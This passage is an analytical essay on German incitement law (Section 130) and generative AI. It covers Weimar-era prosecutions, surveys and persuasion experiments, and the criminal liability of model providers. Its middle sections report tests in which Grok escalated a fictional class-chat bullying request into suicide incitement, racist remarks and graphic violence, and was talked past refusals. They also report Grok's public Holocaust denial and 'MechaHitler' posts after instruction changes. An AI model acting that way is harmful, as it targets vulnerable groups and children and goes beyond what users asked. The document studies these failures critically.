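Critics often argue that Germany has already tried prosecuting hate speech, and that it did not stop the Nazis. Alan Borovoy, a Canadian civil liberties lawyer, wrote in *When Freedoms Collide* (1988) that the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that Hitler destroyed in 1933, had prosecuted antisemitic speech more than 200 times in its last fifteen years. He added that the leading Jewish organisation of the time thought the authorities had mishandled no more than a tenth of the cases. Courts sent Julius Streicher, publisher of the antisemitic weekly *Der Stürmer*, to prison, and repeatedly fined Joseph Goebbels for insulting Berlin's Jewish deputy police chief. Several states banned Hitler from speaking in public. The Nazis used the ban in their advertising, complaining on a poster that he alone among two billion people was not allowed to speak in Germany.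 Mchangama uses the term "Weimar fallacy" for the belief that tougher censorship would have stopped the Nazis.

The usual reply is that enforcement was weak and uneven. Two hundred prosecutions in fifteen years is about 13 a year, in a country of more than 60 million people. The laws available to prosecutors were also inadequate. The old Section 130 required incitement to violence, so prosecutors often relied on the law against insulting religious communities. Speakers could try to avoid conviction under that law by attacking Jews as a race rather than as a religious group. Goebbels had parliamentary immunity from 1928, and amnesties cancelled many sentences.

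Many judges also sympathised with the nationalist right. The statistician Emil Julius Gumbel counted 354 political murders by right-wing offenders between 1919 and 1922, of which 326 went unpunished. After Hitler tried to overthrow the government in 1923, a court sentenced him to five years in prison, but he was free before the end of 1924.

These facts also support the critics. Aryeh Neier, who fled Nazi Germany as a child and later led the ACLU, argued in *Defending My Enemy* (1979) that the Weimar Republic fell because it did not punish political violence, including murder, and that more speech prosecutions would not have saved it.

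The Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote in May 1928, while Prussia still banned Hitler from speaking, and 18.3 per cent in September 1930, after Prussia had lifted the ban. But the Depression had begun in between, so these results do not settle whether the ban had limited their support. Weimar shows that a country can have such laws and still fall to the people they were aimed at. It is much weaker evidence of what the laws can achieve when courts that support democracy enforce them consistently, because the republic never had such enforcement.

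### Who stops speaking?

Both sides can point to surveys to support their claim that the other's policy silences people. The Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, regularly asks whether people can express their political opinions freely in Germany or had better be careful. The share who said they could speak freely fell from 78 per cent in 1990 to 40 per cent in 2023. Critics of speech laws often cite this fall, but it does not show what people are afraid of, which could be a police search, an argument with colleagues or a flood of abuse from strangers.

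*Lauter Hass – leiser Rückzug* (2024), a survey of 3,061 German internet users by the network Das NETTZ and partner organisations, dealt directly with online hate. More than half the respondents said fear made them less likely to express political opinions online or join discussions. The organisations campaign against online hate and chose their questions accordingly. Even so, this finding matches the harm Waldron describes more closely than the Allensbach figure matches the harm his critics fear.

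The criminal law professor Mustafa Oğlakcıoğlu doubts that hate explains much of the withdrawal. In a lecture summarised by Seum and Rückert, he suggested that people may hold back because they expect readers to misunderstand them, or because their comment would get lost among thousands. He also noted that people complained about political apathy long before social media. These alternatives are reasonable, but he offered no data to show that they matter more than hate.

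One finding on the NetzDG counts slightly against him. Using data from Germany and 35 other countries, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube with Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, which the law did not cover. The number of users on the regulated platforms in Germany rose by about 8 per cent relative to the others, whereas it would probably have fallen if stricter moderation had mainly frightened people. But web traffic data do not identify the additional visitors, so the rise does not prove that targeted groups came back.

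There is some experimental evidence that fear of the state can silence people. In the special issue of KriPoZ, Jochen Bung, a Hamburg criminal law professor, discusses a 1975 American study by the psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo. They asked students for their views on punishing cannabis use, and told some that the authorities would receive a video of the interview. The warning made those students more guarded and lowered their respect for the government. Bung, who is mainly concerned with demonstrations, argues that vague offences intensify this effect because people cannot tell where the risk begins. His argument also applies to Section 130, although being filmed for the authorities is a much more immediate threat than a law that most people have never read.

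### House searches and the wrong paragraph

Participants at the Munich conference pointed out that a search can frighten someone whom no court ever convicts, which is one of the critics' better arguments. Neighbours notice when the police arrive early in the morning, and the police may keep the phones and laptops they take for months. Conviction statistics don't record these effects.

But the cases that made such searches notorious mostly concerned insults to politicians. In 2021 police in Hamburg searched a flat because someone had called the city's interior minister a "Pimmel", a childish word for penis, on Twitter. A court later ruled the search disproportionate. In 2024 officers searched the home of a Bavarian pensioner who had shared a picture calling the economics minister, Robert Habeck, a "Schwachkopf" (idiot). He was also under investigation for incitement over a different post,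 which made it easy to confuse the insult case with the incitement case.

The same confusion surrounds a more recent ruling from Karlsruhe. About a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a user of X called Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, then chair of the Bundestag's defence committee, "Adolfine the warmonger". A local court fined him 1,200 euros for insulting a politician under Sections 185 and 188, but the regional court overturned the conviction. The higher regional court confirmed that decision on 17 March, as beck-aktuell's *OLG Karlsruhe* (2026) reported on 14 April. The judges considered any comparison with Hitler a serious attack on a person's honour, but held that the comment was permissible criticism of someone in power because it concerned her position on a pressing political question.

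Section 130 was never at issue, because the user attacked one politician for her policy and she did not belong to a protected group that he wanted to drive out. The case is good evidence that Section 188 leads to prosecutions that should not happen. Christoph Degenhart, a constitutional lawyer, complained that politicians have the internet searched for possible insults and file criminal complaints in bulk. Repealing Section 188 would deal with much of that problem without changing incitement law.

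Section 130 has its own doubtful cases, including the Augsburg posters and the prosecutions of people who wore yellow stars labelled "unvaccinated" during the pandemic, on which courts disagreed. Elisa Hoven, who mentions the stars in her KriPoZ contribution, wants to keep the offence despite its obvious vagueness, but asks prosecutors and judges to read it narrowly and keep their own politics out of it. Investigators also use the same searches for incitement as for insults, so the complaint about intimidation remains even when the two kinds of case are properly separated.

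### Should online speech bring heavier penalties?

Oğlakcıoğlu's main argument, according to Seum and Rückert, is that a speech offence does not generally deserve more punishment just because someone commits it online instead of face to face. Parliament, however, has raised the maximum sentence for insults made in public or disseminated, partly because of the internet's reach and permanence.

He questions the usual reasons for treating an offence as worse when it is committed online. Anonymity may lower people's inhibitions, but he sees no reason why that should make an offence worse. A post stays visible, but that also makes the offence easier to prove and lets other users defend the victim. When thousands of people join in, holding the first speaker responsible for all of them makes the sentence depend largely on chance. Criminal law normally requires some agreement between offenders before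 one can be blamed for what the others did. He would rather help victims through civil law, with simpler proceedings and better access to the platforms.

The argument about pile-ons is convincing for an ordinary user whose insult unexpectedly goes viral, but much less so for someone with half a million followers who knows how they will react. Oğlakcıoğlu himself allows that influencers who mobilise a crowd may be different. Civil remedies also suit individual insults better than incitement, where the target is often a whole group and no single person has an obvious claim. Thomas Goger, a senior Bavarian cybercrime prosecutor, proposed raising the maximum sentence for all insults, so that judges could take reach into account in each case. That would avoid a special rule for the internet but would expose people to harsher sentences for offline insults too.

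The same reasoning applies to the higher maximum penalty that the 2026 bill would set for Section 130(2). The justice ministry cites the wide reach of such content, but dissemination already requires an audience that the sender cannot control, so the existing penalty reflects that reach.

Cornelius Prittwitz, an emeritus professor of criminal law in Frankfurt, is less hostile to punishing speech. In his KriPoZ lecture, he describes the proper role of criminal law against antisemitic speech as necessary but modest. He finds it more than plausible that words are more likely to lead to violence when millions see them, and he thinks the law should make clear that not everything is acceptable to say. But he admits that little is known about whether punishment works. He considers some deterrence "not entirely unrealistic" where the author can be identified, and the evidence doesn't support a much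 stronger claim.

He is also wary of laws that mainly send a message. He accepts that legislation can have symbolic value, but considers such laws illegitimate if they replace measures that might work or harm other rights more than their symbolic value justifies. He thinks Germany has already made its position on antisemitic incitement clear, and that the problem is unconvincing enforcement by the authorities. He therefore opposes new offences, although he agrees with Hoven that Section 130 needs a thorough revision.

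Someone who accepts Waldron's argument might answer that a new offence can reassure a group that existing law overlooks, such as the refugees at sea in Hoven and Witting's example. But if the police cannot provide the protection it promises, people may feel less secure than before. Prittwitz's alternative, convincing enforcement, means finding the people behind anonymous accounts, which often requires the searches that his colleagues in Munich found so intimidating. Reading the offence narrowly, as Hoven suggests, would at least limit those searches to posts that leave little doubt about what the author meant.

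## What generative models produce and what scale changes

The German studies that link hateful posts to attacks use data from 2015 to 2019, when people wrote almost all such posts themselves. Anyone can now use a generative model to make hateful text, pictures and video. How much difference this makes depends on what the models produce on request and whether other people see it.

### A German test of Grok

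Jugendschutz.net is a body that Germany's federal and state governments fund to protect children online. In early 2026 it tested Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people can use on its own website or inside the social network X. It published the results in May in the report *Grok* (2026).

Grok readily produced images with swastikas and SS runes. Testers who asked for a figure in SS uniform often got a swastika armband without requesting one. Some of the pictures looked like old photographs, in sepia or muted colours, and were not labelled as AI-generated. The testers also got a picture of a classroom with the claim that Auschwitz is a lie written on the board. Grok at first refused to make an Islamic State flag, but the testers got one with little effort.

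In its text output, Grok listed 20 posts on X that denied or played down the Holocaust, with account names, links and reaction counts but hardly any context. However, when the testers showed it a picture of Hitler with speculation about the "true" number of deaths, it replied that X's official rules prohibit Holocaust denial.

A swastika falls mainly under Section 86a, while the sentence on the classroom board is the kind of denial that Section 130 covers if somebody publishes it. The testers note that generating such material is not necessarily a crime as long as nobody spreads it in public.

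The testers also invented a group of schoolboys who wanted help attacking classmates in a class chat. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini declined. Grok wrote 30 messages and offered to make them meaner. When the testers accepted, it produced messages telling classmates to kill themselves, then offered to move on to racist remarks and violent fantasies. At one point it cited a rule against assisting violent crime but treated fiction as exempt. It ended with detailed descriptions of rape, torture and murder. The testers saw the same pattern in three runs, both on X and on Grok's website.

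Much of this was abuse of individual pupils, not incitement against a group. But the users had asked for mean messages, and the racist ones came largely from the program's suggestions. A printer or photocopier does not escalate a request in this way.

Grok had been stricter a few months earlier. In June 2025 the testers' request for an SS officer produced a figure without banned symbols, while the same request in January 2026 produced a swastika straight away. In August 2025 Grok had declined to list the denial posts because that could amplify harmful narratives. *Grok* attributes the difference to looser rules. Chance could also explain it, since the testers don't say how many times they repeated either request, but two changes in the same direction make chance less likely.

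### Grok's public posts

Only the testers saw the outputs in that test. Grok can also answer questions in public posts on X, where other people have seen its mistakes. By May 2026, only paying users could use this function.

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted Holocaust denial, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification", according to a letter from US lawmakers (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Around the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions so that it would not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

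xAI announced the same day that it was removing the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). That wording suggests that no effective filter had been in place. The company froze Grok's account on X that evening, although people could still use the chatbot privately.

Its fuller explanation followed at the weekend. An update containing outdated code had been active for 16 hours, the broadcaster KEYT reported. According to the statement, part of which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)), three instructions together led Grok to pick up hatred from a conversation and reinforce it. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way like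 a human.

This explanation is plausible because a few sentences of instructions can greatly change a model's output. It also points to a risk that a human extremist with a few accounts does not pose, since this one mistake could affect the answer to anyone who addressed Grok during those 16 hours.

In November 2025 Grok generated a French post claiming that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, with a technical-sounding remark about ventilation. Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reported that the post was still online two days later and had a million views. Grok's account later called the post wrong and said it had been deleted. X itself published no clarification, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of the platform. When the agency's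 reporters tested Grok that Friday, its answers about Auschwitz appeared accurate. A few test questions can easily miss a rare failure, which may still reach a large audience if enough people use the model.

### How often other models produce hate

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has run several of the larger tests. For its *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, analysts gave 50 hateful or extremist requests to each of four video generators between August and October 2025. OpenAI's Sora 2 produced videos for 20 of the requests, Google's Veo 3 for 40, Hedra for 48 and the older Sora 1 for all 50, so 158 of the 200 requests led to a video.

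Many of those videos would be difficult to prosecute under Section 130. All four tools depicted a visibly Jewish man operating a weather machine, which alludes to an antisemitic conspiracy theory but might not amount to incitement without further context. Three of the four produced a Jewish man with fangs drinking blood, which is much closer to an attack on human dignity. Sora 2 declined that request and several others that the ADL had reported to OpenAI after testing the earlier version, so safeguards can improve once a provider knows what to look for.

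The ADL also tested 17 open-weight models in September 2025. According to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025), the models, which included some from Google, Microsoft and Meta, produced Holocaust denial in about 14 per cent of cases, and their safeguards scored from 57 to 84 out of 100. The Forward reported that two hosted OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored 94 and 75, so the newer GPT-5 scored lower than the best open-weight model.

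Gilson's news report, *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism*, adds in its headline that this took "a really elaborate prompt". The results therefore describe what a determined person could get, not what an ordinary user would get by accident. Open-weight models could produce worse output than these results show, because users can remove the safeguards.

Another ADL project, an index based on more than 25,000 chats with six models, examined ordinary use. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude came first with 80 points out of 100. Grok came last with 21, according to Tom's Guide. The index also deducts points when a model fails to recognise or rebut a hateful claim, for example when it summarises an antisemitic document without comment, so Grok's score does not mean that 79 per cent of its answers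 were hateful. The index also includes a category for bias against Zionism, where people disagree about what counts as hatred and what as politics.

Tests built around antisemitism may make safeguards look better than they are for other groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often models, already fairly old at the time, refused requests aimed at different groups. The models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and less often when it was Christians or atheists. They also refused requests targeting Mexicans much more reliably than those targeting Americans or the French. Section 130 does not distinguish between religions or nationalities in this way.

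The ADL mentions hateful songs from AI generators but gives no rate, so it is harder to judge how often music generators produce them. Providers have also released newer models since these tests, so the 2025 scores are a limited guide to what people can generate now.

### Cost, number, reach and effect

Warnings about "scale" usually combine four quantities: the cost of making an item (such as a post or a video), the number of items people publish, the number of viewers each item reaches, and the effect on each viewer. The total effect is very roughly the product of the last three. A thousand generated posts with ten viewers each get 10,000 views in total, one hundredth of what Grok's single post about Auschwitz had after two days.

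Generative models have clearly reduced the time and effort needed to produce content. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), champion debaters took 95 seconds on average to write a reply of 54 words, while AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. At the debaters' pace, one person would need about 26 hours to write a thousand short posts, which a model could write in minutes. People could already copy a slogan a thousand times with almost no effort, but models make it easy to write a thousand different versions and to produce pictures and videos that used to require skill. The variety may matter to platforms, since software can block exact copies of a known post more easily than new wording.

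The number of hateful items is much less certain. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Deepfakes, digitale Persönlichkeitsrechtsverletzungen und Wirksamkeit bestehender rechtlicher Instrumente* (2026), the federal government explained that police crime statistics follow the provisions of the criminal code and do not, for instance, separate fraud committed with AI from other fraud. It had no figures of its own on how often generated content violates people's personal rights. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, but that evidence covers posts on all subjects. Refusal rates are not enough to work out the number either, because even if a model declines 99 requests out of 100, the total depends on how many people ask and how often they try again.

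There are striking examples of the reach of AI-generated content, but no average figure. Briefly's *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI's New Sora 2 App* quotes an Adweek report that a clip of a Hasidic Jew diving for a coin had nearly 11,000 likes by 17 October 2025 on Sora 2's app, where users can watch and rework each other's videos. It drew those likes even though, according to OpenAI in The Algemeiner's *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI’s New Sora 2 App*, automated systems scan everything in the app's feed.

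The German government's answer to parliament also mentions a website for sexual deepfakes with almost 70,000 items and billions of views, or tens of thousands of views per item. This is only an analogy for propaganda, because people seek out pornography for different reasons. All these cases also became known because they were popular, whereas the typical generated post may have no readers.

### What persuasion experiments measure

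The fourth quantity, the effect on each viewer, is the best studied, although most of the studies concern ordinary politics. Hackenburg and colleagues had people in Britain rate a policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with a human or an AI system, and rate it again. The AI systems moved opinions about 5 points further than champion debaters and 6 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate trial, they were more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for a children's charity.

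The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. When limited to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This is worrying in the case of Holocaust denial, which often relies on a mass of pseudo-technical detail like Grok's remark about ventilation.

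Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Covert persuasion changed opinions far less than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The study assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the one open conversation.

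Neither experiment measured hostility towards a group, which may be easier or harder to shift than a view on policy. The participants also talked with the AI, whereas most people come across hateful content as a finished post. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. The fixed message still moved opinions by about 7 points, but the participants had agreed to read it.

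Average opinion may be the wrong thing to measure. If hateful posts contribute to violence by encouraging a few people who are already close to it, as Müller and Schwarz suspect, attacks could increase while average opinion barely changed. The harm Waldron describes, the loss of assurance, falls on the people a post targets and does not depend on the post persuading anyone.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The systems could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing the systems to use only accurate information greatly weakened their arguments for the theory, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to make them. Participants who had heard a case for the theory did not write noticeably different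 mock social media posts afterwards.

The same technology can also reduce hostility. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI conversations that supplied facts and counterarguments lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) cites an experiment by Thomas Costello and three colleagues in which AI conversations reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants. A persuasive model is not necessarily a likely source of hate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok, the ADL's lowest scorer, the least.

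### Is attention the real limit?

Some observers think that cheaper content changes little, because the scarce resource is attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if superhuman persuasion worked outside the laboratory, its effects should be visible by now, since every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. He finds no evidence of them. He thinks an AI system can win a debate but cannot make people listen. Similarly, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

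Considerable evidence supports this. The covert chatbot achieved almost nothing in eight weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results are the main evidence for superhuman persuasion, accept that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in influencing a mass audience, and that conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes are hard to reproduce when participants aren't paid. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, likewise consider the cost of reaching voters as well as the power to convince them. Recorded incitement cases also fell in 2025, which would be unlikely if there were a flood of generated hatred, even allowing for changes in reporting.

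The argument is weaker where the company that runs the model also controls the platform where its output appears. Grok's post about Auschwitz needed no campaign or network of fake accounts to find readers, because it appeared directly on X, which has a huge readership. Sora 2 also combines a generator and a feed in one app. On such services, an output can reach an audience within seconds of the request, and the provider decides whether to check it first.

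Getting attention is also much easier when the sender picks the recipient. Most people will scroll past a stranger's propaganda, but they are likely to read a message that uses their name and attacks them for their religion, at least until they realise what it is. Models make it easy to write a different message for each victim. How often people use them for this is unknown, but the invented class chat in the jugendschutz.net test shows how little reach such messages would need. A pupil with 30 generated messages already has an audience of classmates, and the paragraph 2 offence of giving hateful content to a minor requires only one recipient.

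## Who commits the offence when a model writes the text

A pupil who sends generated abuse to classmates is as responsible for it as if he had typed it himself, provided he is at least 14. Responsibility is harder to place when the person who asked for a text never shows it to anyone, or when software publishes a text that no human being has read. Four cases cover most of the possibilities:

- Case A: A man asks a hosted chatbot for a text that calls a religious minority in Germany subhuman and urges people to drive its members out. He keeps it on his laptop. In a variant, the user is 15.
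- Case B: The man generates the same text and posts it on an open profile.
- Case C: A company's chatbot account on a social network answers a stranger's question with a post claiming that nobody was gassed at Auschwitz.
- Case D: A programmer retrains an open-weight model on racist propaganda until it reliably produces such texts, then puts the files online for anyone to download.

In each case the words are hateful enough for Section 130, but the outcomes differ because the people involved do and know different things.

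### Why the model is not a suspect

Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, a study of criminal liability for AI products, finds general agreement among German criminal lawyers that current AI systems cannot commit crimes, because they cannot act in the legal sense or at least cannot be guilty. Some scholars leave open the possibility that future systems could. Eric Hilgendorf, for example, has argued that the law could adopt the fiction that robots have free will once they learn by themselves and reprogramming them no longer makes sense. Ibold replies that self-learning systems already exist and that developers can still take them offline and retrain them.

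Her main objection concerns what punishing a machine would achieve. In civil law, some people have proposed making robots "electronic persons" with their own assets, so that an injured person can claim compensation from them. The idea has no comparable use in criminal law, because a court may not punish a manufacturer for somebody else's guilt. Treating the model as a responsible party would more likely help the manufacturer, whose engineers could argue that they were entitled to rely on the model, or that the model's own decision broke the link between their work and the harm.

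Ibold also thinks that only human beings can bear criminal guilt. She is convinced by the criminal lawyer Luís Greco's argument that a machine cannot understand what it means to lose years of its life in prison, but she does not rely on it, because nobody can settle by experiment whether a machine has experiences. She also notes that nobody proposes to prosecute crows and octopuses, although researchers have shown that they behave with surprising purpose.

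Companies are not suspects either, because German law regards a crime as a conscious decision that only a human being can make. A company can still face a corporate fine or a civil order, but to get a conviction, a prosecutor has to prove every element of the offence against a named person. Section 14 of the code, as translated by Gesetze im Internet, extends an offence to a company's representatives only if the offence depends on a special status that the company has. Section 130 applies to anyone, so a manager, even the chief executive, commits the offence only by personally meeting its conditions.

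Intent is difficult to prove in a large firm. A tester may know how often the model fails, while an engineer wrote the instruction that made it fail more often and a manager who knew about neither set the launch date. Ibold discusses this as the "problem of many hands". A court cannot combine what three people knew separately to establish that one of them had intent.

### Case A: a text that nobody else sees

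The man who keeps the text on his laptop commits no offence, because he does not intend anyone else to see it. Paragraph 2 requires a plan to pass the text on whether he produced it or merely obtained it from the chatbot, so the result is the same even though lawyers could argue about which he did.

The provider's staff are not guilty of aiding, because aiding requires someone else to have intentionally committed an unlawful act, and no one has. Even an engineer who hoped the man would post the text has not committed an offence, because German law does not punish an attempt to aid.

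A prosecutor might instead try to treat the staff as perpetrators by arguing that a chatbot open to everyone makes its hateful outputs available to the public. This argument is weak for ordinary outputs, because the text did not exist before the man asked for it and only he received it. It would be stronger if the model returned the same well-known denial pamphlet, word for word, to everyone who asked, because the service would work much like an online archive.

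### If the user is 15

A 15-year-old who keeps the text has done no more than the man did. The teenager is old enough to be criminally responsible, but here the rule on minors protects him. The people who run the chatbot could therefore be perpetrators under paragraph 2, even though the user has committed no offence that they could aid.

The people running the service would need conditional intent both that minors use it and that it will give them punishable content. The first is easy to prove for a popular chatbot, whatever age its users claim to be. The second depends on what particular people knew. A manager who never considered the possibility lacks intent. A manager would have a much weaker defence if they had read a test report like jugendschutz.net's, in which Grok offered racist remarks to supposed schoolboys, and left the service unchanged. It would not help that they could not know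 which child would ask or how the model would word its answer, just as it would not help someone who leaves a box of racist comics outside a school that they do not know which pupil will take one.

Defence lawyers would object that nobody at the company gave a minor anything, since "give" normally describes a person handing something over. But the provision also covers making content accessible to a minor, which is broader and which a person can do with a machine. For example, the owner of a vending machine that sold children comics that incite hatred would not escape liability just because a machine made the sale.

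### Case B: the user posts the text

The user who posts the text is the perpetrator, under paragraph 1 or paragraph 2 depending on whether he adopts it as his own. If he planned to post the text when he generated it, generating it was also an offence.

When a model writes the text, it can be unclear whether the user intended what it says, which is rarely in doubt when people write their own. Someone might ask for a sharp speech against a new mosque, get one that compares Muslims to vermin, and post it without reading to the end. Section 130 does not punish such carelessness. But if a user asked for a text that would make people hate Muslims, the chat history is better evidence of his purpose than most pamphlet writers leave.

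This time there is an offence that the provider's staff could have aided. Three things are necessary:

1. The user must have committed the offence intentionally, which he did.
2. The service must have made it easier. It need not have been indispensable, so it is no defence that he could have written the text himself.
3. The person at the company must have had at least conditional intent, both that the user would commit such an offence and that the service would help him.

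An aider's maximum sentence is three quarters of the perpetrator's, which under paragraph 2 currently means two years and three months.

The third condition decides most cases. Suppose a service answers ten million requests a day, and once in every million its safeguards fail and a user obtains and posts a criminal text. Its managers know this will happen about ten times a day, but not which users will do it. If knowing the statistics were enough for intent, the managers would be aiding about ten offences a day, and makers of word processors and phones would be aiding offences too.

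The courts avoid that result partly by distinguishing conditional intent from conscious negligence. Someone who sees a danger but seriously trusts that it will not materialise is only negligent. This distinction helps little when some harm is statistically certain. Permitted risk is a more useful limit, because it lets people do useful things that will predictably cause occasional harm, as long as they take reasonable care.

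The Federal Court of Justice also has a stricter rule for everyday professional services, which it developed in cases about people such as lawyers and bank employees whose clients were committing fraud or evading tax. A professional who helps a client he knows is set on a crime is an aider. If he merely thinks a crime is possible, he is normally not an aider, unless the client was so obviously inclined to commit one that helping amounted to taking the client's side. Providing a general chatbot to millions of users does not amount to aiding under this rule. This changes if an employee reviewing a flagged account reads the user's plan to flood a local forum with such texts and lets him carry on.

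### The Passau study

Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined the same question for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*. The group included University of Passau scholars and Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors, among them Thomas Goger, who had proposed heavier penalties for all insults. They knew of no earlier study of the provider's liability.

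Two computer scientists wrote a scenario with 11 features that they could change one at a time, such as where the model runs and what its terms of use prohibit. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars then separately assessed the scenarios under German law. The computer scientists compared the answers, and the lawyers discussed their differences until they agreed. The study does not report what they disagreed about, which would have helped show where courts might disagree.

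In the baseline case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately makes a realistic abuse image on his own computer. The developer trained the model with state-of-the-art safeguards but has no control over it after the download. The user is the perpetrator. The person responsible for the model can be an aider if they acted intentionally. That person may be a company's legal representative, an independent developer or a researcher.

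Most changes to the baseline matter because they make that intent easier or harder to prove. Safeguards have the largest effect. If they are state of the art and reduce misuse to a level that criminal law tolerates, aiding is unlikely. If they are missing or outdated, a court may infer that the provider consciously accepted the risk. They have to be up to date when the user gets access to the model. For a hosted model, that means at every request. For an open-weight model, it means at download, so a researcher who leaves an old model in a public archive could become more exposed to liability over the years without doing anything.

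A provider that hosts its model can see what users do with it, and a prosecutor can use that knowledge against the provider. A provider that can see misuse and does nothing is in a worse legal position than one that never saw it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still recommend hosting, because it lets the provider step in when something goes wrong.

They argue that terms of use prohibiting abuse images do not protect a provider, and may even prove that it foresaw the risk and accepted it. Svenja Wölfel, one of the legal scholars, repeats the point in the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*. This goes too far. A ban proves that the provider foresaw the misuse, but not that it accepted it, and a provider who enforces the ban has good evidence that it did not. Only a ban that nobody enforces supports the inference. The study also treats the risk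 assessments that the EU's AI Act requires of some providers as possible evidence of intent, but the same objection applies, since the most careful companies would otherwise produce the best evidence against themselves.

Providers can commit further offences if their services also let users store and share images. A provider who unknowingly stores a user's illegal image is not liable under the DSA, but must block or remove it promptly after learning of it. A provider who knowingly lets users share such images through the service may be aiding their distribution. One who sells users' requests and results, knowing that they include abuse images, can become a perpetrator.

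A provider who adapts someone else's model takes on most of the risk. The original developer is further removed from the user, so aiding is harder to establish, although the study does not rule it out.

The study is an interpretation of the law by a small group of experts, who accept that others may disagree. They knew of no criminal proceedings in Germany against the provider of a generative model, but they mention a precedent from the early internet. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers could reach child abuse images through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

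### What carries over to Section 130

A person who makes a realistic abuse image for private use, or merely possesses one, commits an offence, so the provider can be an aider as soon as the model has delivered the image. With hateful text, there is no offence for the provider to aid until the user publishes the text or generates it in order to publish it.

This also makes intent harder to prove. A provider who knows that users are generating realistic abuse images knows that they are committing crimes, but a provider who knows only that users are generating hateful text does not, because the users may be teachers preparing a lesson, novelists, moderators testing a filter or bigots who will never show it to anyone. The prosecutor also has to show that someone at the company accepted that users would publish the text.

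One of the study's less prominent findings is a better model for Section 130. If an abuse image is artistic, such as a drawing that nobody could mistake for a photograph, making it is an offence only if the user intends to disseminate it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that some risk remains for the provider, who generally cannot tell what users intend. But that uncertainty should mostly favour the provider, since not knowing a user's plans is very different from accepting them.

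The emphasis on safeguards also applies to text in principle, but nobody has defined what "state of the art" means for hateful text. A realistic abuse image is illegal in almost any setting, whereas the sentence "Auschwitz is a lie" is a crime on a placard but lawful as a quotation in a school exercise. The Augsburg poster case shows how far German judges can disagree about a slogan. A filter strict enough to stop every criminal text would also block much lawful work. A court should therefore expect less of a text filter than of an image filter, at least for ambiguous requests. It could still expect a model to decline when a user asks for a leaflet calling for attacks on a minority and says he plans to hand it out.

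The findings on sharing apply best, because paragraph 2 is mainly about making content public. A service that lets users publish their outputs in a feed creates the situation in which hateful text becomes criminal. The DSA protects the provider from liability for what users post there, but only until the provider knows of the illegal content.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also raise the youth protection law, which makes it an offence to give minors access to seriously harmful media, including content covered by Section 130. They leave open whether releasing a model to the general public gives minors access to everything it can produce. Lawmakers drafted the rule with physical media such as books and discs in mind, so applying it to a chatbot would require a strained reading. Section 130 already covers the case of the 15-year-old.

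### Case C: the company's own account

A user who asks a chatbot an honest question about Auschwitz commits no offence if it answers with Holocaust denial. If he deliberately steers the chatbot into denying the Holocaust in a public thread, he is the perpetrator. A prosecutor would not need the Criminal Code's rule on committing a crime through another person, because software is a tool, like a loudspeaker.

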